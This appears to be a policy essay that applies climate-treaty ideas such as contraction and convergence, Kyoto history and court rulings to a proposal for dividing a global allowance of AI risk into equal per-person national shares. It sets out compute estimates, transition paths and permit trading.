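The difference in money disappears if developers use the whole allowance of 1,000 units, because B would then sell its spare licences too. But C still has more power with licences, because it can refuse to sell and force A to cut its risk. With compensation, C can only take the payment, and A may create as much risk as it is willing to pay for unless governments impose a separate ceiling.

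Compensation also need not be equal, and people in countries with few hospitals might deserve more. But if officials set payments by how much money people would accept to face the danger, Californians would probably receive more than Bangladeshis for the same chance of dying. GCI's demand that harm count equally would rule that out.

Agarwal and Narain's plan included both licences, in the form of quotas, and compensation, since part of the fines went to countries that suffered harm. For AI, the case for compensation is stronger than the case for licences because it does not depend on a natural resource that people own together. Supporters of licences can still argue that poorer countries should have the power to refuse, but that argument is about political power and would also support giving those countries a vote on the ceiling.

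### From people to governments, and to future people

Caney's distinction between fundamental and derivative rights explains how a state could hold a share of the risk even if the claim to it belongs to individuals. A person holds a fundamental right because of her own interests, while a state can hold a derivative right as a means of protecting its people's rights, much as a trustee manages money for a child. Others in the climate debate treat states themselves as the basic holders, and Caney places Meyer among them.

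Governments are practical trustees because one person's share is too small to use, and because governments both sign treaties and regulate developers. But a trustee may be dishonest. Caney discusses the economist James Tobin's suggestion that a state might give parents vouchers for their children instead of cash, so that the parents can't spend the money on themselves. A treaty could likewise restrict what governments do with the proceeds. *Sharing the atmosphere* goes further and argues for allocating emission entitlements to individuals, while treating the management of those entitlements as a separate question. How far people can trust their government partly determines whether it may sell the share and whether the money should go directly to individuals.

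Future people have no government to act for them. Agarwal and Narain cite a study by the International Project for Sustainable Energy Paths that included them. It divided a carbon budget of 300 billion tonnes for the years up to 2100 among regions by person-years, meaning how many people would live in each region and for how long. Industrialised countries would have used up their share by 1999.

A yearly limit on AI risk does not fully solve this problem, because people born in 2060 would receive shares in 2060 only if no catastrophe comes first. This year's developers endanger everyone who might live later, and those people receive none of this year's shares. Nobody can compensate a person who never comes to exist, and philosophers disagree about whether such a person has lost anything. The problem is clearer if humanity survives a catastrophe but permanently loses control of AI. People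 born afterwards would certainly suffer from that loss of control, but they would have had no licence to withhold and received no payment.

According to Caney, a theory of justice must not allow people to do things now that would make it impossible to give later generations what the theory says they are owed. For AI, this supports lowering the global limit on risk more than dividing it differently, because countries could have equal per-person shares of a total that is unfair to everyone born later.

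### Need, wealth and past contribution

Governments could instead divide the allowance by need. Arler reports that in the climate debate, Olav Benestad of Norway proposed higher emission rights for cold countries, where people have to heat their homes. Agarwal and Narain themselves objected to treating the methane from a subsistence farmer's rice field like the exhaust from a luxury car. For AI, a poor country's strongest needs are for uses such as diagnosing disease or teaching children, and it can meet them with models from abroad. Need therefore supports a claim to affordable access more than a claim to create risk.

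Another option is to charge countries according to their ability to pay. *Resolving equity issues in greenhouse gas negotiations* compared charging countries by wealth with charging them by pollution, and found that charging by pollution would take a larger share of developing countries' income. For AI, charging by wealth and charging by risk would give more similar results, because so much of the risk comes from companies in one very rich country. Ability to pay is a sensible rule for funding inspectors and safety research, but it does not determine who should be allowed to create the risk.

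Past contribution can support opposite conclusions about who should get a larger share. Bovens (2011) describes the view that developing countries deserve larger emission rights because developed countries caused most of the problem. He also considers the view, drawing on John Locke's theory of property, that long use of a resource gives people some claim to keep using it.

The first view is weaker for AI than for climate change. Carbon dioxide from 1950 is still warming the planet, but an AI project that ended safely leaves little risk behind, unless its developers published dangerous methods or released a model that anyone can still run. The second view has some force, because companies built data centres before any limit existed and would lose part of their investment under one. That might justify a transition period like the one in contraction and convergence, but an investment that takes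 a few years to pay off does not justify a permanently larger share.

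## How much would each country get?

Contraction and convergence would give the United States most of the risk allowance at first and about 4% at the end. How fast its share fell, and who received the difference, would depend on a few choices that negotiators could easily mistake for technical details. Nobody can measure how much risk each country creates now, so the figures below use each country's share of the world's AI computing power. This is an imperfect substitute, because some models that use little computing power may also be dangerous.

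### The rule

Governments would follow four steps:

1. Set the world's risk allowance for each year, B(t).
2. Work out each country's share of current use and its share of the world's people.
3. Choose a weight, w(t), that rises from 0 in the first year to 1 at the convergence date.
4. Average the country's two shares using that weight, and multiply the result by the allowance.

As a formula:

national share in year t = B(t) × [(1 − w(t)) × share of current use + w(t) × share of population]

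In the simplest version, w, the weight given to population, rises by the same amount every year. A country with 75% of current use and 4.2% of the world's people would start with 75% of the allowance, have 39.6% halfway through and end with 4.2%. If governments had also halved the allowance by the midpoint, the country's 39.6% share would equal about a fifth of the original world total.

The proposal from the Global Commons Institute (GCI) also allows paths other than the straight line. GCI's *Contraction & Convergence*, a collection of endorsements and explanations, reprints a World Bank summary in which the final level, the date and the path are all negotiable.

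*Convergence formula*, which documents an online climate calculator, gives two other methods. Each year, both close part of the gap between a country's present share and its share of population. By default, the calculator divides the gap by the number of years left, so with 20 years to go a country closes a twentieth of it. This produces the straight line again unless populations change, in which case the country's path is adjusted each year.

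The other path is exponential. Countries close very little of the gap in the early years and much more of it later, which spares them a sudden change when the treaty begins. With the calculator's standard setting and a 20-year transition, a country that starts at 75% would still have about 66% after ten years and 41% after fifteen. It would then have to give up nearly all the rest in five years. A government might therefore be willing to sign the treaty but leave later governments to decide whether to comply.

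### The figures

The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the United States at about 75% of the world's AI compute, China at 15% and the European Union at 5%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has estimated where the world's AI chip clusters were in May 2025, and its figures for the United States and China match these. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such figures for China as lower bounds because they include only systems that researchers could verify.

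Epoch AI has since used a different method, based on customs records and data on domestic chip production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the European Union's share at less than 5%.

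The next table combines these estimates with United Nations population figures for 2025, when the world had about 8.2 billion people. It assumes a straight-line transition and unchanged populations. Epoch's headline figures do not list India or Africa separately, so the table counts their compute as zero. Each percentage point of compute that India actually has would add half a point to its halfway share and nothing to its final share.

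| Country or group | Share of AI compute (start) | Halfway | Share of population (end) | Position at the end if use does not change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 38.1% | 4.2% | deficit of 67.8 points |
| China | 10% | 13.6% | 17.2% | surplus of 7.2 |
| India | about 0% | 8.9% | 17.8% | surplus of 17.8 |
| European Union | 5% | 5.2% | 5.5% | surplus of 0.5 |
| African Union | about 0% | 9.4% | 18.8% | surplus of 18.8 |
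| of which Nigeria | about 0% | 1.4% | 2.9% | surplus of 2.9 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 24.8% | 36.5% | surplus of 23.5 |

To carry on as before, the United States would have to buy every spare unit in the world. It would also be almost the only large buyer, which could help it keep the price down.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates the world's AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, or one chip for every 480 people. Equal per-person shares would give Nigeria about 490,000 chips and the United States about 720,000. The United States has more than twelve million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Google has roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, which is about six times the United States' equal share.

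AI compute is far more concentrated than carbon emissions are today. *Sharing the effort under a global carbon budget* (Höhne and Moltmann, 2009) calculated that contraction and convergence would require industrialised countries to cut their emissions by 95% between 1990 and 2050, while global emissions fell by 80%. The United States would have to cut its AI compute by 94% even if the world total did not fall at all.

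Some small countries would also be deficit states. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects about 370 gigawatts of AI data centres worldwide by 2031 and lists an announced 5-gigawatt project in the United Arab Emirates. That project would be about 1.4% of the world total in a country with 0.14% of the world's people, so the Emirates would need roughly ten times their equal share. India has announced the same amount and would still have most of its share left. Some of these data centres may never be built, and an American company might use the one in the Emirates, in which case a treaty would have to specify which country's share it counts against.

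### Is China a buyer or a seller?

The 2025 estimate put China close to balance, with 15% of compute and 17.2% of the world's people. The newer estimate puts its share of compute at 10%, which makes it a surplus state even though it hosts some of the world's leading AI developers. A treaty meant to restrain both frontier states could therefore leave China with permits to sell.

How much each country would get depends on how inspectors count compute. Europe 2031 puts China at about 11% of the world's AI compute when measured by electrical power, but only about 5% when measured in H100s, because Chinese chips do less computing with the same electricity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gets a much larger figure, the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, by including smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. That would be about 16% of Stanford's world total, though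 the two totals come from different methods and ChinaTalk is confident of its own only to within a factor of ten. Still, all of these central estimates are below China's share of the world's population.

Rented chips make up roughly a fifth of China's compute, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. If a Chinese company trains a model in a Malaysian data centre, a treaty could count the compute against Malaysia, where the chips are, or against China, where the company is. Counting by location would be easier for inspectors, but it would let a deficit state's companies use up other countries' shares by renting there, without their own government having to buy any.

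During a transition, a country with more current use gets a larger allowance, so China would gain by declaring smuggled chips that it would otherwise want to hide. In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the true number could be less than half or more than twice that. China could also complain that its current use is low partly because the United States restricts chip exports, so a rule based on current use rewards the United States for holding back a competitor.

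China's surplus also depends on the size of the cap. China would get 17.2% of the allowance and has 10% of today's compute, so it would have permits to spare only while the allowance stays above 58% of today's world total. If governments cut the total in half, China would have to buy permits. A poorer country's percentage can rise every year while the amount it may use falls. Höhne and Moltmann find a similar effect for emissions. By 2050, convergence would require China to reduce its emissions to more than 70% below their 1990 level, and even India would have to go slightly below its own.

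### Counting models and companies instead

Governments could count each country's leading AI models instead of its chips. A simple count would be a poor guide to risk, because a modest university model would count as much as the largest that OpenAI has trained. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* instead adds up the computing power used to train the notable models in Epoch's database. The United States and China account for nearly all of it, and China would be a buyer if its part came to more than 17.2%. Data centres in Malaysia or Ireland would hardly matter unless somebody trained a leading model there, and almost every country other than the United States and China could sell nearly its whole share.

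Counting compute by where its owner is headquartered barely changes the American position. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Other American companies also own chips, so the total for American owners must be higher. Some of those chips are abroad, and a treaty that counted by owner would count an American-owned data centre in Finland against the United States' share.

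The United States is far over its equal share whichever measure governments choose, and India and Nigeria are probably far under theirs. China has the most reason to argue about the measure, since the choice could determine whether it is a seller.

### How long should the transition last?

The United States would gain a lot from a longer transition. The next table shows each country's average share of the allowance over the first 20 years, assuming the allowance and populations stay constant.

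| Country or group | Equal shares from the start | Converge over 10 years | Converge over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 21% | 38% |
| China | 17% | 15% | 14% |
| India | 18% | 13% | 9% |
| African Union | 19% | 14% | 9% |

Doubling the transition from 10 years to 20 would give the United States 80% more over the period and India a third less. In a statement that GCI reprints, Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the IPCC, said that converging on equal shares faster, relative to the speed of contraction, was a way to answer demands that rich countries take responsibility for their past emissions.

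Climate negotiators could plan over 40 years, because the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide lasts for centuries and adds to the warming from everyone else's emissions. Even 20 years is a very long time in AI, where the world's computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. With a 20-year transition, the United States would still hold more than half the allowance after six years. If the most dangerous models arrive in those six years, American companies will have held most of the allowance to build them, and equal shares will come too late to matter much.

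A short transition might lead the United States to refuse to sign. Over ten years, its share of the world's allowance would fall by almost seven percentage points every year, which is more than the entire European Union would ever hold. Governments could offer it a longer transition in exchange for a lower cap, but poorer countries would then get less, both because the total would be smaller and because their shares would rise more slowly. British MPs raised a similar point in 2009, when they asked Adair Turner, who chaired the UK's climate advisory committee, whether faster contraction would also require faster convergence. He agreed that it would.

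The starting year also matters. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that uses Epoch's data, reports that the United States received 60% to 63% of the world's new AI compute each year from 2022 to 2024, and 78% in the first half of 2026. The United States would therefore start with about 60% of the allowance if the treaty defined current use by the earlier period, and 78% if it used the later one. The gap between the two would shrink to nine percentage points at the halfway stage and disappear by the convergence date.

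A government that expected the treaty to use next year's figures would also have a reason to build as many data centres as possible this year. Using figures from a year that has already ended would remove this incentive, but countries that had only just begun to build would get nothing.

### Whose population counts?

If shares follow current population, a country's share grows when its population grows faster than the world's. Critics of equal per-person emission rights worried that this would discourage governments from slowing population growth. The usual remedy is a cut-off year. *Convergence formula* describes a version that uses each year's actual population until the cut-off and the cut-off year's population from then on. In 2009, the Global Humanitarian Forum, a Geneva organisation led by Kofi Annan, recommended contraction and convergence with a population base year.

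For AI, the worry that equal per-person shares would encourage births is probably exaggerated. If the whole allowance were worth $100 billion a year, an invented figure, each person's share would be worth about $12 a year. No couple would have a child for that, especially if the money went to their government. A government that gained a million citizens would receive only $12 million a year toward their schools and hospitals.

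Exaggerating the population would be much cheaper than increasing it, because a country wouldn't have to pay for more schools. Many countries go ten years or more between censuses, and an official could add five million nonexistent people to the total and claim their shares. A cut-off year would limit this to a single dispute over that year's figures. An international body could also make the population estimates, as the United Nations already does.

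Freezing the population figures used to set each country's share would gradually make the shares per person unequal. The United Nations expects Nigeria to grow from about 238 million people in 2025 to 359 million in 2050, while China shrinks from 1.42 billion to 1.26 billion. With a 2025 cut-off, Nigeria would have 2.9% of the allowance in 2050 instead of 3.7%, and China would have 17.2% instead of 13%. China's allowance per person would then be 70% higher than Nigeria's. Africa as a whole would lose most, because its share of the world's people should rise from under a fifth to about a quarter.

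Governments could avoid much of this by writing the United Nations' population projections into the treaty. Nigeria's share would then rise on a fixed schedule with its projected population, but it would gain nothing from having more births than projected or from inflating a later census. Errors in the projections would still give some countries too much or too little, and each government would have a reason to lobby the forecasters before the signing.

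Counting only adults would also weaken the incentive, because a newborn would add nothing to the country's share for eighteen years, but it would move a large part of the allowance away from countries with young populations. About half of Nigerians are under eighteen, compared with roughly three in ten people worldwide, so Nigeria's share would fall from 2.9% to about 2.1%. The African Union's would fall from 19% to about 14%. China's share would rise to nearly 20%, and the United States' share would rise from 4.2% to about 4.7%.

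Counting only adults makes sense if a share is like a vote, which children do not have, but less sense if a share is compensation for danger, because a catastrophe would kill children too and take more years of life from them. Most arguments for equal shares rest on the premise that nobody has a greater claim to a common resource than anybody else, which gives no reason to exclude children.

### A later start for poorer countries

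Contraction and convergence would put every country under a limit at once. Common but differentiated convergence, a variant that Höhne and others proposed in 2006, would let poorer countries wait. In the version that Höhne and Moltmann tested, industrialised countries begin to converge immediately. A developing country has no binding limit until its emissions per person reach a threshold, which they set between 22% and 35% below the world average in their calculations. It then begins to converge too. Since the average falls as rich countries cut their emissions, a country can reach the threshold without increasing its own.

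For AI, this makes the dispute over how much compute China has, including smuggled and rented chips, much more important, because it would determine whether a frontier state initially faced a limit. If China has 10% of the world's compute, its compute per person is 42% below the average, and it would start with no limit. If it has 15%, its compute per person is only 13% below the average, and it would have to start converging immediately.

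The exemption might not last. If China's compute stayed constant and the American total fell by 3.4 percentage points a year, the world average would drop enough to put China over the lowest of those thresholds after about three years. A treaty could also name the frontier states and give none of them a delay, whatever their income.

Exempt countries use more, so the others must use less to keep the world within the same total. Höhne and Moltmann's scenarios ended in 2050 with between 0.58 and 0.74 tonnes of emissions per person under ordinary contraction and convergence, and between 0.42 and 0.64 tonnes with the delayed start.

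The delay would also take away most of what surplus states could gain from national shares. Höhne and Moltmann consider it an advantage that the variant removes what some negotiators call "tropical hot air", the sellable allowances that countries such as India and Indonesia receive beyond what they need. A country below the threshold could still accept a voluntary target and sell what it saved by beating it, with no penalty if it missed. But it would no longer receive a surplus just for having low emissions. That was a reasonable exchange for a country that expected to build many power stations and wanted time before facing a limit. Nigeria has no frontier AI developers to protect from a limit, so it would lose an allowance it could sell and gain little from the delay.

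## Why did equal per-person rights never enter a binding climate treaty?

Equal per-person emission rights would have required rich countries to pay for emitting more than their share, and developing countries to accept a limit on their own emissions. Neither group ever agreed to its part. India and the African countries pressed for equal rights during the Kyoto Protocol negotiations, but the United States rejected the idea on the last night.

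### India, the African Group and the US Senate

The 1992 UN climate convention notes that developing countries' emissions per person are low and that their share of the world total will grow, but it gives no country a quota. Three years later, in Berlin, governments agreed to negotiate targets for industrialised countries. *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge, 2000) recounts that this agreement, the Berlin Mandate, ruled out any new commitments for developing countries. This protected them from limits, but without limits they could have no surplus emission rights to sell.

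The Indian government argued around this time that tradable quotas could make matters worse unless they were part of a programme to equalise consumption per person across countries. Meyer and Weir (2006) quote this statement in *Support Grows For Equity-Based Global Warming Plan*. They also report that the African Group, which negotiates for Africa's governments, proposed contraction and convergence in August 1997. Both writers campaigned for the idea.

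The US Senate had set out its position a few weeks earlier in *S. Res. 98* (1997), known as the Byrd-Hagel resolution after its two main sponsors. For the United States to sign, any climate agreement that limited industrialised countries' emissions had to include scheduled limits for developing countries in the same period, and it must not seriously harm the American economy. The resolution passed 95 to 0, with five senators not voting, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997). It was not legally binding, but the Constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so President Clinton's negotiators could hardly ignore it.

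Meyer and Weir see the resolution as unexpected help for the African proposal, since both called for limits on every country. They have a point about the first condition, because contraction and convergence would have given India a limit from the start, although one that soon rose well above its emissions. But the senators worried about lost jobs and higher energy prices, and a treaty that made Americans buy permits from India would probably have failed the condition about economic harm.

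### The last night in Kyoto

When the Kyoto conference opened in December 1997, Chen Chimutengwende of Zimbabwe, the outgoing president of the talks, made two demands that were hard to reconcile. He called for a fair way to divide emission limits and an equitable level of future emissions, but he also said that developing countries could not take on new commitments. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–11 December 1997* (1997), a detailed record of the conference, shows that both demands were raised again on the final night.

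By then the negotiators had nearly settled the industrialised countries' targets, all measured against 1990 emissions. Raúl Estrada, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the talks, had drawn up a list of national targets and bargained over it with the delegations, and several of the targets changed in the last two days.

| Country or group | Estrada's draft | Final target |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | −8% | −8% |
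| United States | −5% | −7% |
| Japan | −4.5% | −6% |
| Russia | −5% | 0% |
| Australia | +5% | +8% |
| Iceland | +10% | +10% |

In Kyoto, governments bargained over national targets without a formula and then added them up. Tuvalu's delegate noticed that the draft gave the overall cut as 6% while the national targets added up to 5.2%, and Estrada explained that 6% had been an estimate. A per-person treaty would have started with a total and divided it among countries by population.

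Delegates began debating emissions trading after one in the morning on 11 December. The United States wanted industrialised countries to be able to buy and sell parts of their allowances. China, India and several others proposed deleting the text on trading. India then proposed an amendment requiring rules "for equitable allocation of initial entitlements" before trading could begin, and Zimbabwe asked for a global ceiling based on contraction and convergence. China's delegate called equitable rules a matter of human rights.

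The American delegation strongly objected that India's amendment would make the system unworkable, though it suggested that governments might want to return to parts of the two proposals later. Estrada warned that delegates might be about to "blow up" the agreement and suspended the meeting. After the break he moved trading into a separate article, which let industrialised countries trade but did not mention entitlements. The article left the rules for later, especially those on verification, reporting and accountability.

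Developing countries also defeated proposals for limits on themselves. A draft article would have let them adopt targets voluntarily, and Samoa supported it on behalf of 35 countries. India, China, Brazil and the oil exporters opposed it, and Estrada dropped it for lack of consensus. New Zealand proposed that developing countries, except the poorest, should accept binding limits in a later period. The G-77 and China, which negotiate as a bloc for developing countries, answered "no" and pointed to their low emissions per person.

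In its closing analysis, Earth Negotiations Bulletin treats India and China's attack on emissions trading partly as a tactic. The attack delayed the start of trading and exhausted the supporters of voluntary targets shortly before the article on those targets came up. India had been asking for fair entitlements since Berlin, so the demand was probably sincere. But India also opposed a limit, and under a global cap a country's entitlement is its limit.

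### From Kyoto to Paris

The idea gained more support after Kyoto than before it. In 2000 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an independent body that advised the British government, recommended that Britain press for a global agreement based on contraction and convergence. Using that formula, it calculated that Britain should cut its carbon dioxide emissions by about 60% by 2050. The government adopted the 60% target in 2003 but did not make the formula its negotiating position. According to the Global Commons Institute, Joke Waller-Hunter, who ran the UN climate secretariat, said the same year that meeting the convention's goal "inevitably requires" contraction and convergence.

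Equal per-person rights came closest to entering UN climate law in one clause of the rules for Kyoto's trading mechanisms. Industrialised countries were to cut emissions at home in a way that helped narrow the gap in emissions per person between rich and poor countries. The clause is in the preamble to decision 2/CMP.1, which ECOLEX's *Principles, nature and scope of the mechanisms* (2005) dates to that year's Montreal conference. It set no date or amount for narrowing the gap and gave nobody a right to emit.

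In 2007, Manmohan Singh, India's prime minister, promised that his country's emissions per person would never exceed those of developed countries. The same year, Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, proposed that emissions per person in emerging and industrialised countries should eventually become equal. In remarks that the Global Commons Institute reprints, she added that she could not imagine emerging economies being allowed to emit more per person than Germany and its peers.

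Both leaders described a ceiling on developing countries' emissions, and neither offered those countries surplus emission rights to sell. Singh's promise constrained India little, since its emissions per person were a small fraction of Germany's. It put pressure on rich countries, because the faster they cut their emissions, the lower India's ceiling would fall.

In 2009, the German Advisory Council on Global Change, a group of scientists who advise the German government, worked out what equal rights would mean. It started with a budget of 750 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2010 to 2050, which gave a two-thirds chance of keeping warming below 2°C. Dividing this by the world's population in 2010 gave each person about 110 tonnes. At 2008 emission rates, the United States would use up its share in six years, Germany in ten, China in 24 and India in 88. Countries that ran short could buy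 unused emission rights from others.

Governments met in Copenhagen that December but didn't adopt this plan or any other formula. A draft by the Danish hosts leaked in the first days, and critics calculated that it would let people in rich countries emit almost twice as much in 2050 as people in poor ones. The leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa then negotiated a short accord in which each country would set its own target, and the conference took note of the accord without adopting it.

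The Paris Agreement of 2015 made this approach permanent. Every country must submit a pledge and update it every five years, but it chooses the content and is not legally obliged to meet the target. Governments are asked to explain why their pledges are fair, and each may pick the definition of fairness that suits it.

This design also helped with the Senate. Biniaz points out in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel* that the resolution covers agreements signed in December 1997 "or thereafter", so it did not apply only to Kyoto. Under Paris every country makes a pledge, which partly addresses the senators' complaint about unequal treatment. Because the emission targets were not binding, President Obama could join without asking the Senate to vote.

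### How much money would have changed hands?

In the late 1990s the United States had about 4% of the world's people and 25% of its yearly emissions, by Meyer and Weir's figures. Burning fossil fuels released about 24 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year worldwide, so Americans were emitting about five billion tonnes more than an equal share. At $13 a tonne, a price the World Bank later used, permits for the excess would have cost $65 billion a year, compared with the roughly $7 billion the United States then spent on foreign aid.

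The real bill would have been smaller at first, because convergence would have taken decades and companies would have cut emissions wherever that was cheaper than buying permits. Later it could have been much larger. In *Sharing the Burden of GHG Reductions* (2008), Jacoby and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled a halving of world emissions by 2050. If rich countries fully compensated developing countries for the cost of cutting emissions, transfers would exceed $400 billion a year in 2020 and reach about $3 trillion a year in 2050. These figures are for full compensation rather than equal shares, but they indicate the amounts at stake. In Copenhagen, rich countries promised $100 billion a year by 2020. They reached that amount two years late, and much of it was in loans.

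Counting past emissions would raise the cost to developed countries. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed an equal carbon budget per person for 1900 to 2050, equivalent to 2.33 tonnes a year. They estimated developed countries' excess at about 460 billion tonnes. A World Bank summary reprinted by the Global Commons Institute puts the value of this excess at $59 trillion, but at the stated price of $13 a tonne, 460 billion tonnes would be worth about $6 trillion.

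These sums help explain why no American government supported equal shares. But rich countries did let Russia have a surplus. Its emissions had fallen steeply with the collapse of Soviet industry, so a target equal to its 1990 level gave it many more allowances than it needed, and it could sell the rest. Samoa's delegate complained in Kyoto about such "hot air", but negotiators accepted it because they wanted Russia to take a binding target. They might have accepted a surplus for India on the same terms, but India was refusing a binding target.

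### Did developing countries refuse their own proposal?

Many governments in poorer countries saw a limit on emissions as a limit on growth. In Kyoto, India's delegate objected to losing "equitable environmental room to grow", and Uganda's delegate predicted that voluntary commitments would not stay voluntary. Their suspicion was reasonable, because industrialised countries had promised in 1992 to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, and many were going to miss that goal. Brazil's delegate summed up the response as "until you deliver, we don't discuss."

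The same fear arose in Copenhagen. The draft accord would have had the world halve its emissions by 2050 and rich countries cut theirs by 80%. According to Mark Lynas, who was in the room as an adviser to the Maldives, China's negotiator insisted on removing both numbers, even though the 80% cut applied only to rich countries. The reason may be that the two targets together would have implicitly capped emissions from developing countries, including China and India. Suppose that rich and developing countries each produce half of the world's emissions. After the cuts, rich countries would emit 10% of the original total and developing countries would emit 40%, a fifth less than they started with.

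The African Group did not share this refusal and asked for a system that would have capped its own members. India did refuse, but no American government ever offered it an equal share in exchange for a cap, so it never had to choose between its demand for equal entitlements and its opposition to limits. American politicians demanded only the cap. India Environment Portal's *High anxiety* reports that Jim Sensenbrenner, who led a group of American legislators at the conference, criticised Vice President Al Gore for not making clear that the administration would refuse any treaty that left out China, India, Mexico, Brazil or any other country. Twelve years later, the Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* argued that any new agreement that violated the resolution should fail as Kyoto had.

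### China's changing interest and the rival formulas

China would have gained from equal yearly shares only while it emitted less per person than the world average, because a country above the average would have to buy permits instead of selling them. It passed that average in the mid-2000s. In 2013 it also passed the European Union, emitting 7.2 tonnes per person to the EU's 6.8, according to the Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists. Passing the EU attracted more attention, but it did not change whether China would buy or sell permits.

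The change cannot explain what happened in Kyoto, because in 1997 China's emissions per person were about a third of Europe's and its delegates supported India's demand. It does help explain why equal yearly shares had lost their most powerful potential supporter by the time of Paris. The Chinese researchers' budget is consistent with this, since it counts from 1900 and so includes many decades in which China emitted very little. India's emissions per person are still far below the average, and it still argues for equal shares.

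In 1997 Brazil proposed accounting for past emissions differently, by setting industrialised countries' targets according to how much each had contributed to the rise in global temperature. The conference sent the proposal to a scientific committee. The case for counting past emissions has grown stronger since then. In a 2025 decision published by the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC 2025), governments acknowledged that past emissions account for at least four fifths of the carbon budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. Equal per-person rights starting now would therefore cover at most the remaining fifth.

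Equal per-person rights were one of a growing number of proposed formulas. When the talks began in 1991, Meyer and Weir recall, the United States suggested that every country cut emissions by the same percentage, which would have suited the largest emitter best. Greenhouse Development Rights, a later proposal from a group of researchers and campaigners, bases each country's share of the cuts only on income above about $20 per person per day and the emissions that go with it. According to the World Bank summary, it would assign the United States 29% of the cuts needed by 2020, the European Union 23%, China 10% and India about 1%.

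Countries tended to favour formulas that treated them well, so disagreement over principles reflected disagreement over money. The number of formulas is therefore a weak explanation on its own. Governments agreed on national figures in Kyoto without agreeing on a principle, and they could have done the same for a global deal if the main countries had wanted one. A better explanation is that rich countries would not fund a surplus for countries that had no cap, and most large developing countries would not accept a cap from rich countries that had not yet cut their own emissions.

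### What have the courts decided?

Equal per-person shares are now used mainly to assess national climate targets. Researchers who study whether a pledge is fair usually consider them alongside other measures, such as past emissions and ability to pay, and judges have begun to use the results.

In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court considered a national budget of 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards, which government advisers had calculated from Germany's share of the world's population. The judges used this budget to show that the country's climate law would leave very little of it for the years after 2030, but they did not rule that the constitution requires equal shares.

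The European Court of Human Rights went a little further in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), brought by an association of older Swiss women. The Swiss government argued that there was no accepted method for setting a national carbon budget. The judges cited an estimate that, with equal shares per person from 2020, Switzerland could emit another 0.44 billion tonnes of CO2 for a 67% chance of meeting the 1.5°C limit. Under its planned cuts, it would use this up by about 2034. The court observed that Switzerland was therefore allowing itself more than even an equal share, and found a violation of the right to private and family life.

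The word "even" suggests that the judges saw an equal share as generous for a rich country. But they did not order Switzerland to adopt one. They required states to set a carbon budget or an equivalent measure of future emissions, with a timetable for reaching net zero, and left the method of calculation open. The judgment also does not give people in countries such as Bangladesh or Nigeria a right to emit, or any government emission rights to sell.

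The International Court of Justice gave a non-binding advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025. The judges concluded unanimously that governments do not have unlimited discretion over their Paris pledges, which must reflect their highest possible ambition and together be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The court's expectations of each country depend on its past emissions, level of development and national circumstances. The opinion does not prescribe equal per-person shares, and its criteria could support asking a rich country to do more than an equal share would require.

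### Which obstacles would return with AI?

Equal per-person shares of AI risk would revive the dispute over transfers. Dozens of rich countries would have shared the cost of buying carbon permits, but the United States would have to buy nearly all the AI permits. Thirty-four senators could block such a treaty. Equal shares would meet the Byrd-Hagel demand that every country have a limit, but American companies' payments to foreign governments would raise the same objection about economic harm.

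Poorer countries would have less reason to refuse a cap on AI risk than a cap on emissions. India needed more electricity in 1997 and most of it came from coal, whereas very few countries need to train a dangerous AI model in order to develop. But if the treaty used all AI computing power as a proxy for risk, a limit could also restrict the data centres that India wants for hospitals and businesses, and its government might object as it did in Kyoto.

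Past use should cause less trouble for AI than for climate, because old AI projects leave little of the lasting harm that old emissions do. But China's interests could change much faster. Its per-person emissions passed the world average about fifteen years after Agarwal and Narain proposed equal shares. China now has less AI computing power per person than the world average, so it would be a seller of shares, but a few years of rapid building could make it a buyer during the negotiations.

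An AI treaty would need fewer countries to agree than a climate treaty. Kyoto could take effect once 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that had produced 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It did so in 2005 without the United States. An AI treaty could not work without the United States, but a deal between the United States and China would cover about 82% of the world's AI computing power. The two governments could bargain over two numbers, much as Estrada bargained over his list, without a general formula.

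That would make a limit easier to negotiate but equal shares harder to obtain. Climate negotiators needed India because its future emissions could undo everyone else's cuts. The two frontier states have less need for India's or Nigeria's consent to limit their own AI companies. They depend more on Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them. But Taiwan and the Netherlands together have about 0.5% of the world's people, so they would have little reason to insist on dividing the allowance by population.

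## How would shares be sold or leased, and who would set the price?

A treaty with equal shares would give Bangladesh or Nigeria an amount of permitted risk, but no income until somebody bought it. The price would depend on the number of buyers and on what the sellers could do with unsold shares.

### A transfer, step by step

In the three-country example, A needs 600 more units of risk and C has 600 that it doesn't use. At the start of the year, an international registry credits 600 numbered units to C's account. Each unit can be in only one account at a time, so C can't sell the same unit to both A and B.

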